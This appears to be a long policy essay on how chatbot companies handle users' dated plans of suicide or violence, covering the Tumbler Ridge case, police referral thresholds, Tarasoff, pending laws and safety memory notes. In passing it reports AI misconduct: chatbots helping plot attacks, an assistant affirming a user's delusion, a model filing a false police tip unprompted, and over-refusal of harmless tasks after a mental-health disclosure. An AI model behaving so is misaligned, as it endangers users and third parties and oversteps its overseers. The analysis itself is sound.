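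In version B, a suicide banner might not appear, so the referral depends on the assistant. Crisis line staff can also talk to someone who feels persecuted and exhausted, and an urgent mental health assessment is at least as important in this case.

In either version he may say no. He may mean that he won't speak on the phone, or that he won't speak to a stranger, and he might accept something else. The assistant could reply:

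> All right, you don't have to phone anyone. What puts you off it? If it's having to talk out loud, you could text instead, and I can help you with the first line. I'm still asking you to let one person know about Friday before you go to sleep tonight. Who would be the easiest to tell?

If he is afraid of being locked up, the assistant shouldn't dismiss the fear or make it worse with frightening stories. It can suggest a service that doesn't send emergency responders without consent, where one exists, or a friend who could sit with him while he calls. If he refuses those too, he could make a safety plan, with or without Koko's tool, and agree on a time on Wednesday to reconsider calling.

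The assistant should keep talking with him whether or not he agrees to the referral. It should raise the referral again whenever he mentions Friday, and once more before he leaves, but not in every message, because he would soon stop reading it. If he logs off without agreeing, the assistant's last message should include the crisis line's number so that he sees it when he next opens the app.

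## When a company should tell the police

Referral leaves the user to decide whether to seek help. In version B of the Friday case, where the man says he will "make the neighbour stop", that may not be enough, because the neighbour could get hurt whether or not the man calls a crisis line. The company that runs the assistant may be the only other party that knows about the plan, and it has to decide whether to tell the police. Companies mostly made such decisions in private until a school shooting in Canada in February 2026.

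### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might attack real people and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

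OpenAI later said that it had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a police referral. It also told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

The local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The chats and the guns would each have looked more serious to someone who knew about both, but the employees who read her chats presumably didn't know about the guns, and the police didn't know about the chats.

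The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two members of her family at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

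On 26 February, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. She also wrote that under its current rules, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June to the police.

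O'Leary said the work on those rules happened "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its test before the attack. If so, it apparently did not apply the new test to accounts it had already banned. Any company that changes its threshold could recheck recent cases with little extra work, since its staff have already read them once.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. Victims' families sued the company, and on 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that a warning to police could have prevented the attack, and that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to give one. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could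 lead to violence. In October, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the attack.

It is hard to judge whether the June decision was reasonable given what the staff had read, because the chats are not public. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It is also uncertain what a call to police in June, eight months before the attack, would have achieved. Police might have removed the guns again, or found no crime and left.

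### How OpenAI's test changed

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers decided that a user was about to seriously injure someone else. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, replaces "may refer" with "we notify" and requires the risk to be both imminent and credible.

The larger change is in what the user must have said. The earlier test reportedly required the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The February letter and the April statement both describe the criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing all three. The table compares the earlier test with the April statement.

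| What the user has said | Target, means and timing all required | April 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Something violent will happen on Friday, with no target | No referral | Possible, if the rest of the conversation makes it credible |
| He will hurt a particular colleague, with no date | No referral | Possible, if reviewers think he will act soon |
| He will hurt the colleague on Friday and has a weapon | Referral | Referral |
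| He will hurt the colleague next summer and has a weapon | Probably no referral, because it is not imminent | Unclear |

If a threat includes a date but no target, the police know how long they have but not whom to protect. They can visit the user if the company can identify him, but they can't warn anyone else. If it includes a target but no date, they can warn that person right away but can't say how long he should be careful. Both threats would fail a strict test that requires a date and a target, even though the user may have kept the missing detail to himself.

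OpenAI kept the word "imminent". A user no longer has to say when he will act, but reviewers still have to believe it will be soon. If he gives no date, they have to judge from other signs, such as whether he has begun to prepare or talks as if he has no other option.

The word "imminent" doesn't fit the Tumbler Ridge account well. If OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today, either its staff now see signs of immediate danger that they missed in June, or they are using "imminent" more loosely than most people would. Under a clearer rule, staff would first judge whether the user seriously means to hurt someone, then use the date to decide how quickly they have to act.

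Because the looser test doesn't require a date, more of its flags will be false alarms, as in the earlier worked example, and a company depends much more on the people who read the flagged conversations.

### From a flag to a phone call

A general chatbot has no hidden connection to emergency dispatchers, according to Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911*, so someone at the company has to alert the police. The April statement describes how a case at OpenAI reaches that point.

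OpenAI first uses automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms, to scan what users write and do. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on. A small number of cases go to a more detailed investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

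OpenAI built part of this system in response to an earlier attack. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about materials and where to get them on his route. OpenAI found the conversation only after police had named him. It then set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts its investigators to worrying activity, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

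The April statement sets no time limit for any of these stages. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour, and it should review threats against a third person at least as quickly. If a user says on Tuesday evening that they plan an attack for Friday, and the case waits two days for a reviewer and another day for an investigator, it won't reach the police until the day of the attack.

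A reviewer may also need information from outside the chat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that his team looks at where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to carry out the threat. These checks make a report more reliable, but they require the company to investigate someone who may have done nothing wrong.

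Banning a user is a poor substitute for deciding whether to tell the police. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds a serious violation, and it describes its policy on violence as "zero-tolerance". A ban stops ChatGPT from helping any further, at least on that account. But it also ends the conversation in which someone might have talked the user out of his plan, and he can open another account or use another company's chatbot. If staff think a user is dangerous enough to ban for planning violence, they should decide whether to refer him to the police before they close the account, and write down their reasons.

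The company has a conflict of interest, because a transcript handed to the police may include its chatbot's part in the planning. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect badly on its technology. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked ten chatbots for help in plotting an attack, and the chatbots assisted 80% of the time on average, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. OpenAI says it is cautious because a mistaken police visit can cause distress. Both motives can be real, and outsiders can't tell them apart because both favor not reporting.

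### Anthropic, Google and others

Anthropic reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company had published no threshold for either referral.

The first user, in San Francisco, allegedly wrote in August that he owned a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, reports that he told a newspaper he had been joking, and that police neither charged nor detained him. The second, a woman in Florida, allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company decided the threat was credible. She now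 faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a "diary".

The press accounts give a target in both cases but no date, so Anthropic seems willing to refer a threat that has no date. Two cases are too few to infer a rule from. In the first, the person threatened runs the company that made the decision, so it doesn't show whether a threat against an ordinary neighbour would get the same attention.

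Google's general policy on user data allows the company to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy does not require disclosure or specify what a Gemini user would have to write before staff considered it. The complaint in the Gavalas case describes 38 flags and no restriction on the account.

Companies may soon have a less drastic option than calling the police. ThroughLine, which supplies the helplines for several chatbots, is helping to develop a tool in New Zealand that would direct people with violent extremist tendencies to human and chatbot-based support, Kaye reported for Reuters in April 2026. The tool is meant for extremism, so it would probably not suit a man who is afraid of his neighbour, but a similar tool could.

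Whatever route a company chooses, a person should decide whether to tell the police. In October 2026, Al Jazeera reported that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. A model that can file reports unprompted could produce false alarms faster than police could check them.

### The duty to protect in therapy

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. According to the court's later opinion, he did not name her, but the therapist could easily have identified her, and Poddar said he would do it when she came home from a summer in Brazil, which made it a dated plan in the sense used here.

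The therapist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October, after she returned.

In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another step. The therapist in this case had called the police, but his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff, which is why the duty is usually described as a duty to protect and not just to report.

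Most states now recognise some version of this duty, as Lior notes, but they differ on what triggers it. California later limited liability by statute to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, though the threat need not include a date. Colorado requires a threat of imminent violence, but the target can be people identifiable by their connection with a place, such as a school. In 2016, Washington's highest court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named. The Texas Supreme Court declined in 1999 to create such a duty. A chatbot company that serves every state would therefore face different rules for the same message, depending on the state.

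UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggesting that the therapist's duty might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". The argument for this is that a company with flagged chats has special knowledge of a danger and can easily pass it on. Lior adds that the duty may even be easier to impose on a company than on a therapist, because American AI companies operate under much weaker privacy rules than therapists, who owe strict confidentiality.

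But a therapist has met the patient. She can ask him questions, watch how he reacts and see him again next week, and she is trained to judge what he means. A company's reviewer reads text written by a stranger and usually can't ask anything. Even with these advantages, therapists predict violence poorly, so reviewers will probably do worse.

The difference in scale is just as important. A therapist sees dozens of patients, while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by early 2026. Lior warns that if companies become liable for threats they know about, they might cut back their monitoring to avoid learning of them. She also points out that many violent messages identify no target, so it would be unclear whom to warn. She proposes a narrow duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case.

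In some ways, though, the company is better placed than a therapist. It has a verbatim record of several weeks, perhaps including messages sent at three in the morning. Its model can also ask the user questions that its reviewer can't, and the reviewer can read the answers. But a therapist who hears of a plan has not usually spent weeks agreeing with the delusion behind it, as the assistant may have. The law tends to expect more from someone who has helped to create a danger than from someone who merely learns of it. If the assistant's agreement made the man surer that his neighbour was interfering with the broadcasts, the company's position is weaker than that of a bystander with special knowledge. The therapist's duty is therefore a reasonable model for a company whose staff have read a clear threat, but a poor one for conversations that nobody has read.

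### The case for compulsory reports

American law permits companies to report threats but does not require it. The Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from giving the contents of a customer's messages to the government. It makes an exception when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's privacy law has a similar exception. On this basis, Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* concludes that OpenAI broke no law by staying silent in June 2025, and argues that the law should change.

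Van Dort's model is the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to a national tipline, which forwards the report to the police. Large providers that fail to report face fines of up to $850,000. The law does not require providers to search for the material. Van Dort would have companies send serious threats to a similar tipline, where experts would decide whether to tell the police. This would spare companies the hardest judgements and reduce the conflict of interest that Marple described.

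Marple compares chatbot companies to banks, which must file suspicious-activity reports on transactions that may involve crime. He thinks chatbot companies should have to file similar reports, because the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. The Tumbler Ridge case supports him on one point, since the police had a record of guns and mental health visits that OpenAI's staff could not see.

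A threat is much harder to recognise than an illegal image. Software can match a known image against a database, and possessing it is a crime whatever the user intended. "I'll make him stop" could be a threat, a line of fiction or a plan to complain to the landlord. If companies face heavy fines for missing a threat and none for reporting a harmless remark, they will report many harmless remarks. Mike German, a former FBI agent, said in an article republished by The Star that the police can't do much with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable".

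Zadig raised a constitutional problem with requiring companies to look for threats. American courts limit searches by the government, but not usually searches by a private company acting on its own. If the law compelled companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the state and their checks as unreasonable searches. Zadig thought this could make things worse, presumably because evidence from companies' current voluntary checks could become unusable. Van Dort's version partly avoids the problem because it requires a report only after a company's own system has flagged something. It would still give companies a reason to look less, which is what worries Lior.

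### The privacy case

Civil liberties lawyers object to the monitoring as well as the reports. Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", although she found the danger of mass-casualty attacks hard to dismiss. People use chatbots to think aloud, and a system that looks for users planning attacks has to scan every user's conversations, including their confessions, fantasies and drafts.

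Mistaken reports would harm people who had done nothing wrong. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, and that a low threshold could flag a novelist working out a murder plot. A police visit might do the novelist little harm, but visits to people in a mental health crisis can turn violent. If a man already believes that someone is watching him, officers who know what he typed would seem to confirm it. The officers might also have incomplete information and expect an armed attacker.

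The second drawback of reporting is that it can discourage users from disclosing their plans. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that fear of intervention without consent keeps some people from seeking help, even though 988 treats the police as a last resort. If users expect a chatbot to report them, the man might still go to his neighbour's door on Friday, but he would no longer tell the assistant on Tuesday. The company then couldn't report him, and the assistant couldn't try to talk him out of it.

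Nobody has measured how large this effect would be among chatbot users. The Florida woman apparently did not realise that employees could read her chats, which suggests that disclosure now depends partly on users not knowing the rules. A safety system should not rely on that ignorance, because each publicised arrest reduces it. It would be fairer to tell users plainly, before anything goes wrong, when staff may read a chat and when they may call the police. Some users would then say less, though others might say more if they learned that ordinary anger and private misery are not reported.

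The privacy argument is strongest against a duty to scan all chats and against reports based only on software flags. It is weaker once a trained person has read a conversation and believes the user means to kill someone. By then the company has already invaded the user's privacy, and keeping quiet would not undo it.

### "Between 988 and 911"

*Between 988 and 911*, a proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, tries to separate these situations. Its title refers to the American phone numbers for crisis support and emergencies. According to its summary, conversations with chatbots may reveal violent planning before the user has made a public threat or clearly broken the law. The proposal distinguishes what a company does itself from what it reports to the government.

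Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police after a person had reviewed them. They could decide whether to refer material that is concerning but not clearly illegal. When the threat seems to come from a personal crisis, 988 could be another source of support. Companies would also have to write, publish and follow a policy for escalating cases of violence. They would have no general duty to monitor users, and regulators would judge them on whether they followed the policy in good faith.

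The word "specific" makes the first category narrower than OpenAI's current test. Based on what OpenAI has said, the June 2025 account would probably have fallen under the company's discretion, so the proposal might not have led to a call to the police. The proposal would still have forced OpenAI to publish its threshold beforehand, and the dozen employees could have argued about a public rule instead of a private one. It is also hard for employees to enforce a rule against a company's leaders when nobody outside the company can read it.

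Involving 988 is appealing when someone's threat grows out of a delusion, because he needs care more than arrest. It works best if the assistant offers him the number and he calls. If the company passed his details to 988 without his consent, the counsellor would be dealing with a frightened stranger who had not asked for help, and the counsellor might still have to decide whether to send the police.

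### Suicide plans and the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy and because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

OpenAI still appears not to refer adults to the police over self-harm. Its April 2026 statement mentions the police only for harm to others. For self-harm, OpenAI describes crisis resources, messages urging the user to seek emergency help, and alerts to people close to the user. But the statement does not explicitly repeat the earlier policy, so this is an inference from what it leaves out. Teenagers are an exception. In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

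Chats about killing oneself and chats about killing a neighbour are equally private, so privacy alone does not explain why they are treated differently. The better argument is that a police visit might injure the suicidal person, and most suicidal people will accept some other kind of help. The target of a threat has agreed to nothing and can't protect himself from something he has never heard of.

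OpenAI's policy leaves a gap when a suicidal adult has begun to act, refuses every other kind of help and has named no trusted contact. The 988 Lifeline would require its counsellor to request emergency services for him, while OpenAI would apparently leave the decision to him. OpenAI has a weaker basis for acting than a counsellor does, because its staff can't talk to him and may not know where he is. But if a reviewer reads that an attempt is under way and he has given an address, privacy is a weak reason for doing nothing.

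A company should treat a plan that involves both killing and suicide as a threat to others. Chail expected to die at Windsor Castle, and Van Rootselaar killed herself after the shooting. If a company sorts a message as "self-harm" because its software detects that first, it could apply the stricter privacy rule to a planned attack.

### Laws and bills in 2026

Canada's main response is Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. It would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce it.

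The bill's rules on contacting the police mainly require companies to disclose their practices. Companies would have to describe any protocols they have for telling the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use them, according to *Bill C-34*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* reports that the Commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Much would depend on that guidance and on later regulations about emergency measures. A figure for how often a company calls the police would be more useful alongside the number of calls that turned out to be false alarms.

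Critics think the bill would lead to over-reporting even without an explicit duty to report. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and large penalties would push companies to monitor more chats and report more of them to the police. It puts the maximum penalty at 3% of global revenue, while GALA puts it at the greater of C$20 million or 5%. Either penalty would be enough to make a cautious company report when in doubt. Before the government introduced the bill, michaelgeist.ca's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) had already objected to using an online-harms law to regulate AI. A House of Commons committee was still studying C-34 as of 5 December 2026, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

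In the United States, state laws on crisis protocols deal mainly with suicide and self-harm, and Hanson notes that none sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

A California bill on companion chatbots, the PAUSE Act, would also cover threats to others. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the chatbot would warn the user when the system first detected a "credible crisis expression". If the system detected a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a person had reviewed the case. The company could then lift the pause, suspend the account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities". The bill's main strength is that it guarantees somebody reads the conversation. But the pause would stop the assistant from replying just when the man had repeated his threat, and he might well take the earlier warning as advice not to mention Friday again.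 A better version would require the human review but let the conversation continue in the meantime.

On 3 December, ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that a coalition of state and local prosecutors was also urging AI companies to expand their safeguards.

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to promptly inform the authorities when they come across content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety, as Van Dort notes. Legislators wrote the act with services that store and share users' posts in mind, so it is unclear how far this duty covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

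### Version B on Tuesday and Wednesday

In his message on Tuesday evening, the man gives a target and a day, but he does not mention any means or say that he will hurt his neighbour. The table applies the main tests to that message and to a clearer one, in which he says that he will attack the neighbour on Friday and has something to do it with.

| Test | "Make the neighbour stop" on Friday | A clear threat, with preparations |
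|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all required | No referral | Referral |
| OpenAI's April 2026 statement | Only if the earlier conversation points to violence | Referral |
| California's rule for therapists | No duty yet, because he has not clearly threatened violence | Duty to protect the neighbour |
| The NYU proposal | The company decides | Referral after human review |
| Van Dort's tipline | Possibly a report, for experts to assess | A report |

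Most of these tests give the same result for the clear threat, so the difficult part is deciding what to do between the two messages. The software should send Tuesday's message to a reviewer that night, with the date marked, so that the case doesn't wait in a queue until Thursday. Meanwhile, the assistant has asked him what he means by making the neighbour stop, and his answer will be the most useful evidence the reviewer gets.

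If the user says he is going to ask the neighbour to turn down a radio, and nothing in the previous weeks suggests violence, the reviewer should not call the police. His delusion alone is not enough reason to call, because most people with delusions don't attack anyone. The reviewer should keep the case open until after Friday and look again if he returns to the subject.

Suppose instead that he ignores the question, and on Wednesday asks when the neighbour gets home. The assistant refuses to help. He still hasn't explicitly threatened violence, so the case still wouldn't meet the strict test. But he has a grievance, a day and a victim next door, and he won't say why he wants to know when the man will be there. The reviewer should pass the case to investigators within the hour. If he said anything violent about the neighbour in earlier weeks, that is probably enough to call the police on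 Wednesday.

If he says plainly that he will attack the neighbour, the company should call at once. It should tell the police what they need to protect both men and leave out the rest of his private life. The message might read:

> A user has told our assistant that he will attack his next-door neighbour on Friday. He believes the neighbour is interfering with radio messages meant for him. Our assistant agreed with him about those messages for several weeks. He lives alone and says he has made preparations. We have no information from outside the conversation and could be wrong. We ask you to warn the neighbour and, if possible, send someone trained in mental health crises.

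The company asks the police to warn the neighbour because of what happened to Tarasoff. It probably doesn't know the neighbour's name, but officers who have the user's address can find out who lives next door. The sentence about the assistant's agreement may embarrass the company, but it lets the officers know why the user is so sure of himself and that he may expect the assistant to take his side.

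The assistant should keep talking to him while this is going on, and it should not promise to keep his plan secret. If he asks whether it will tell anyone, it can answer:

> I can't call anyone myself. People at the company can read this conversation, and they may contact the police if they think someone could get hurt. I don't want you or your neighbour to be hurt. Will you stay in your flat tonight and let me help you reach someone who can come over?

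The user may be angry, and he may close the app. If he closes it, the reviewer should tell the police that too, because they would otherwise think somebody was still talking to him.

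## What to remember, and what to do after the date passes

On Tuesday, the man from version A tells the assistant that he will "join them" on Friday. On Thursday, he opens a new chat and asks for help finding a home for his cat. The model can't see Tuesday's messages from the new chat, so it will probably write him a cheerful advertisement. If it could see them, it would have reason to ask why the cat needs a new home this week.

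Ordinary memory may not help. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can store short statements about a user, such as that he is vegetarian, and such systems usually add them to the instructions for each new conversation, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues explain in *PersistBench* (2026). This memory is meant to make replies more personal, so it might miss a suicide plan altogether, or keep it for years as it would a food preference.

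### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not use them to personalise replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

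OpenAI did not specify how long the limited time is, or whether it starts from the conversation or from the planned date. It also did not mention any way for users to read, correct or delete a note.

OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe replies across several conversations rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The wording suggests that these are relative gains. If so, the final share of safe replies could be low or high, because OpenAI did not give the starting rates.

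| Safe replies before the update | After a 39% gain | After a 52% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 30% |
| 40% | 56% | 61% |
| 60% | 83% | 91% |

Because no rate can exceed 100%, the starting rates can't have been higher than about 72% for suicide and self-harm and 66% for harm to others. The earlier version must therefore have failed at least about 28% and 34% of the time, respectively, in these deliberately difficult tests. The update also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gains came from the notes.

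OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that two-thirds of the notes had a trivial flaw or, on a scale from one to five, that five-sixths were perfect and one-sixth got the lowest score. The difference matters for a dated plan because a note with the wrong date could be worse than no note.

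No other large AI company appears to have announced an equivalent, and no outside group appears to have tested OpenAI's version. Outside checks of other safeguards have found problems, as Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) reports.

The closest independent research used a memory system that academics built themselves. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between an assistant with memory and fictional users based on the real chat histories of 22 people. Each simulation ran for 60 sessions, and most included a crisis halfway through. Some fictional users brought the crisis up again later and others never did.

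The assistant rarely gave bad advice, but it often omitted support that clinicians expected. In the suicide simulations, it did so in 59% of scored sessions when users did not return to the subject, compared with 31% when they did. Most often, it failed to follow up or plan next steps. The researchers tested one assistant on scripted crises and used language models as judges, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT. The results are still a reason to doubt that an assistant will act on a crisis merely because it has a record of one.

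### A note for Thursday

Suppose that on Tuesday the man confirmed that joining "them" meant dying, and agreed to text a crisis line. A good note might read:

> On Tuesday 17 November, the user wrote that he will "join them" on Friday 20 November, referring to voices he reports hearing on the radio. When the assistant asked, he said he was thinking about killing himself. He said he had made no preparations, but did not answer when asked whether he might act sooner. He lives alone and had told nobody else. He agreed to text a crisis line, but the assistant does not know whether he did. The assistant had told him that the broadcasts were meant for him. It has withdrawn this and should not repeat it. The assistant should ask about his safety at the next contact, and delete this note on 4 December unless he mentions the plan again or gives a new date.

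The note includes and explains the phrase "join them" because he may use it again. It gives the calendar date because "Friday" would mean a different day to a model that reads the note the following week. It includes the unanswered question so that the assistant can ask it again, and the retraction so that a new conversation doesn't start with the old agreement.

The note's expiry date should depend on the date of the plan. If a company deleted every note after 30 days, a note about a plan for next summer would disappear months too early. Keeping the note until two weeks after the date is a judgement that no trial has tested. Postponements are common enough that deleting the note on Saturday morning would be reckless, but a record of one bad week shouldn't be kept for years. If he names a new date, the assistant should update both the note and its expiry date.

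A note also has to change what happens next, unlike the 38 flags that Google allegedly logged in the Gavalas case. The assistant must be able to read the note before it answers the question about the cat.

### Notes that make things worse

A careless summary could present the man's belief as fact. If the note above were shortened to "Voices in the broadcasts have invited the user to join them on Friday", a new model might accept it as background. In tests by Aquilina and colleagues, summarising the conversation made models more likely to agree with delusions, and a stored note could have that effect in every later conversation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls memories "silently authoritative" when a system reuses them as if they were established knowledge.

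To test how strongly stored beliefs affect a reply, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models memories about a user and then a neutral question that called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the user's beliefs or identity in 97% of cases. In a separate set, models brought memories from one part of the user's life into their answer to an unrelated question in 53% of cases. Ordinary users would see these failures much less often because the researchers had searched for examples that would make models fail, but a stored delusion is the kind of example they were looking for.

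Letting a model correct its memory can make its answers safer. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a mixture of accurate and misleading memories on subjects including mental health. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 77% of the first questions. A safety instruction reduced this to 49%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20%. GPT-4o improved much less, from 89% to 59% with both. Whoever writes a safety note should therefore be able to correct it, though it is better to word it correctly from the start.

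The second danger is that a label such as "suicidal, delusional, possibly dangerous" could affect how the assistant treats him long after he has recovered. The label does not record what happened or when. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to a short user biography and gave models a series of tasks. With the sentence, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 46% of the harmless tasks, compared with 38% with the biography alone and 28% with no biography. The effects were mostly modest, and many were not statistically reliable. Still, a man who asks for help with his tax return next spring should not be refused because of something he wrote in November.

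In version B, the note also concerns the neighbour. It should record that the man "believes his neighbour interferes with the broadcasts", never that the neighbour does.

### When he comes back

If the man returns before Friday, the assistant should ask about the plan near the start of the conversation, whatever he has come for. Min and colleagues point out that an unprompted check-in could reduce the risk of a relapse or be an unwelcome reminder. Before the date, an unwelcome reminder is much the smaller harm. In answer to the question about the cat, the assistant could write:

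> I can help you think about your cat. First, on Tuesday you told me you were thinking about killing yourself on Friday. Is that still on your mind? Is it why you're looking for a new home for him?

On Friday, which begins at midnight, the assistant should first ask whether he is safe at that moment and who is with him. It should not count down the hours or treat the day as significant, because he may be waiting for a sign that it is.

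He may come back on Saturday, which is a good sign but does not prove that the danger is over. If he believed that voices had chosen Friday, he might begin to doubt them, or he might conclude that he misunderstood and they meant another day. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that when one mission failed, Gemini gave his son others. The assistant should not gloat or offer an explanation that preserves the belief, such as that the voices have postponed the date. It can ask how Friday was, whether he is still thinking about dying, and whether he has another day in mind.

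If the user says he's fine and asks for a recipe, the assistant could reasonably ask one more direct question, then give him the recipe. In some of Min and colleagues' simulations, the user claimed to be fine while showing signs of distress, and the assistant timed its advice better in that situation than in any other. This is only mildly encouraging, because the timing of its advice can't show whether the assistant noticed the distress.

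The assistant made a different mistake with users who became upset and then withdrew. In those conversations, 18% of its advice suggested longer-term steps before the user was ready, compared with 10% when the user was recovering steadily. A man who has just got through Friday may need sleep and company on Saturday more than a list of life goals. Once he has said the plan is over and has someone to talk to, the assistant can stop raising it unless he does.

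### What follow-up from people achieves

For decades, health services have sent messages to people after a crisis, with some success. The best-known trial, *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001), followed 843 people who had left psychiatric hospitals in San Francisco between 1969 and 1974 and had refused or soon dropped further treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of them to receive short letters and did not contact the other 454.

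Each letter came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital. It expressed the hope that "things are going well for you" and invited a reply but did not request one. The researchers worded every letter differently and responded to any replies. They sent letters monthly at first, then gradually less often, for a total of 24 over five years.

After two years, about 1.7% of the people who got letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of those who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. It was not significant over the full five years, and by the fourteenth year it had disappeared. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back to say they valued the letters, and 11 asked for them to stop.

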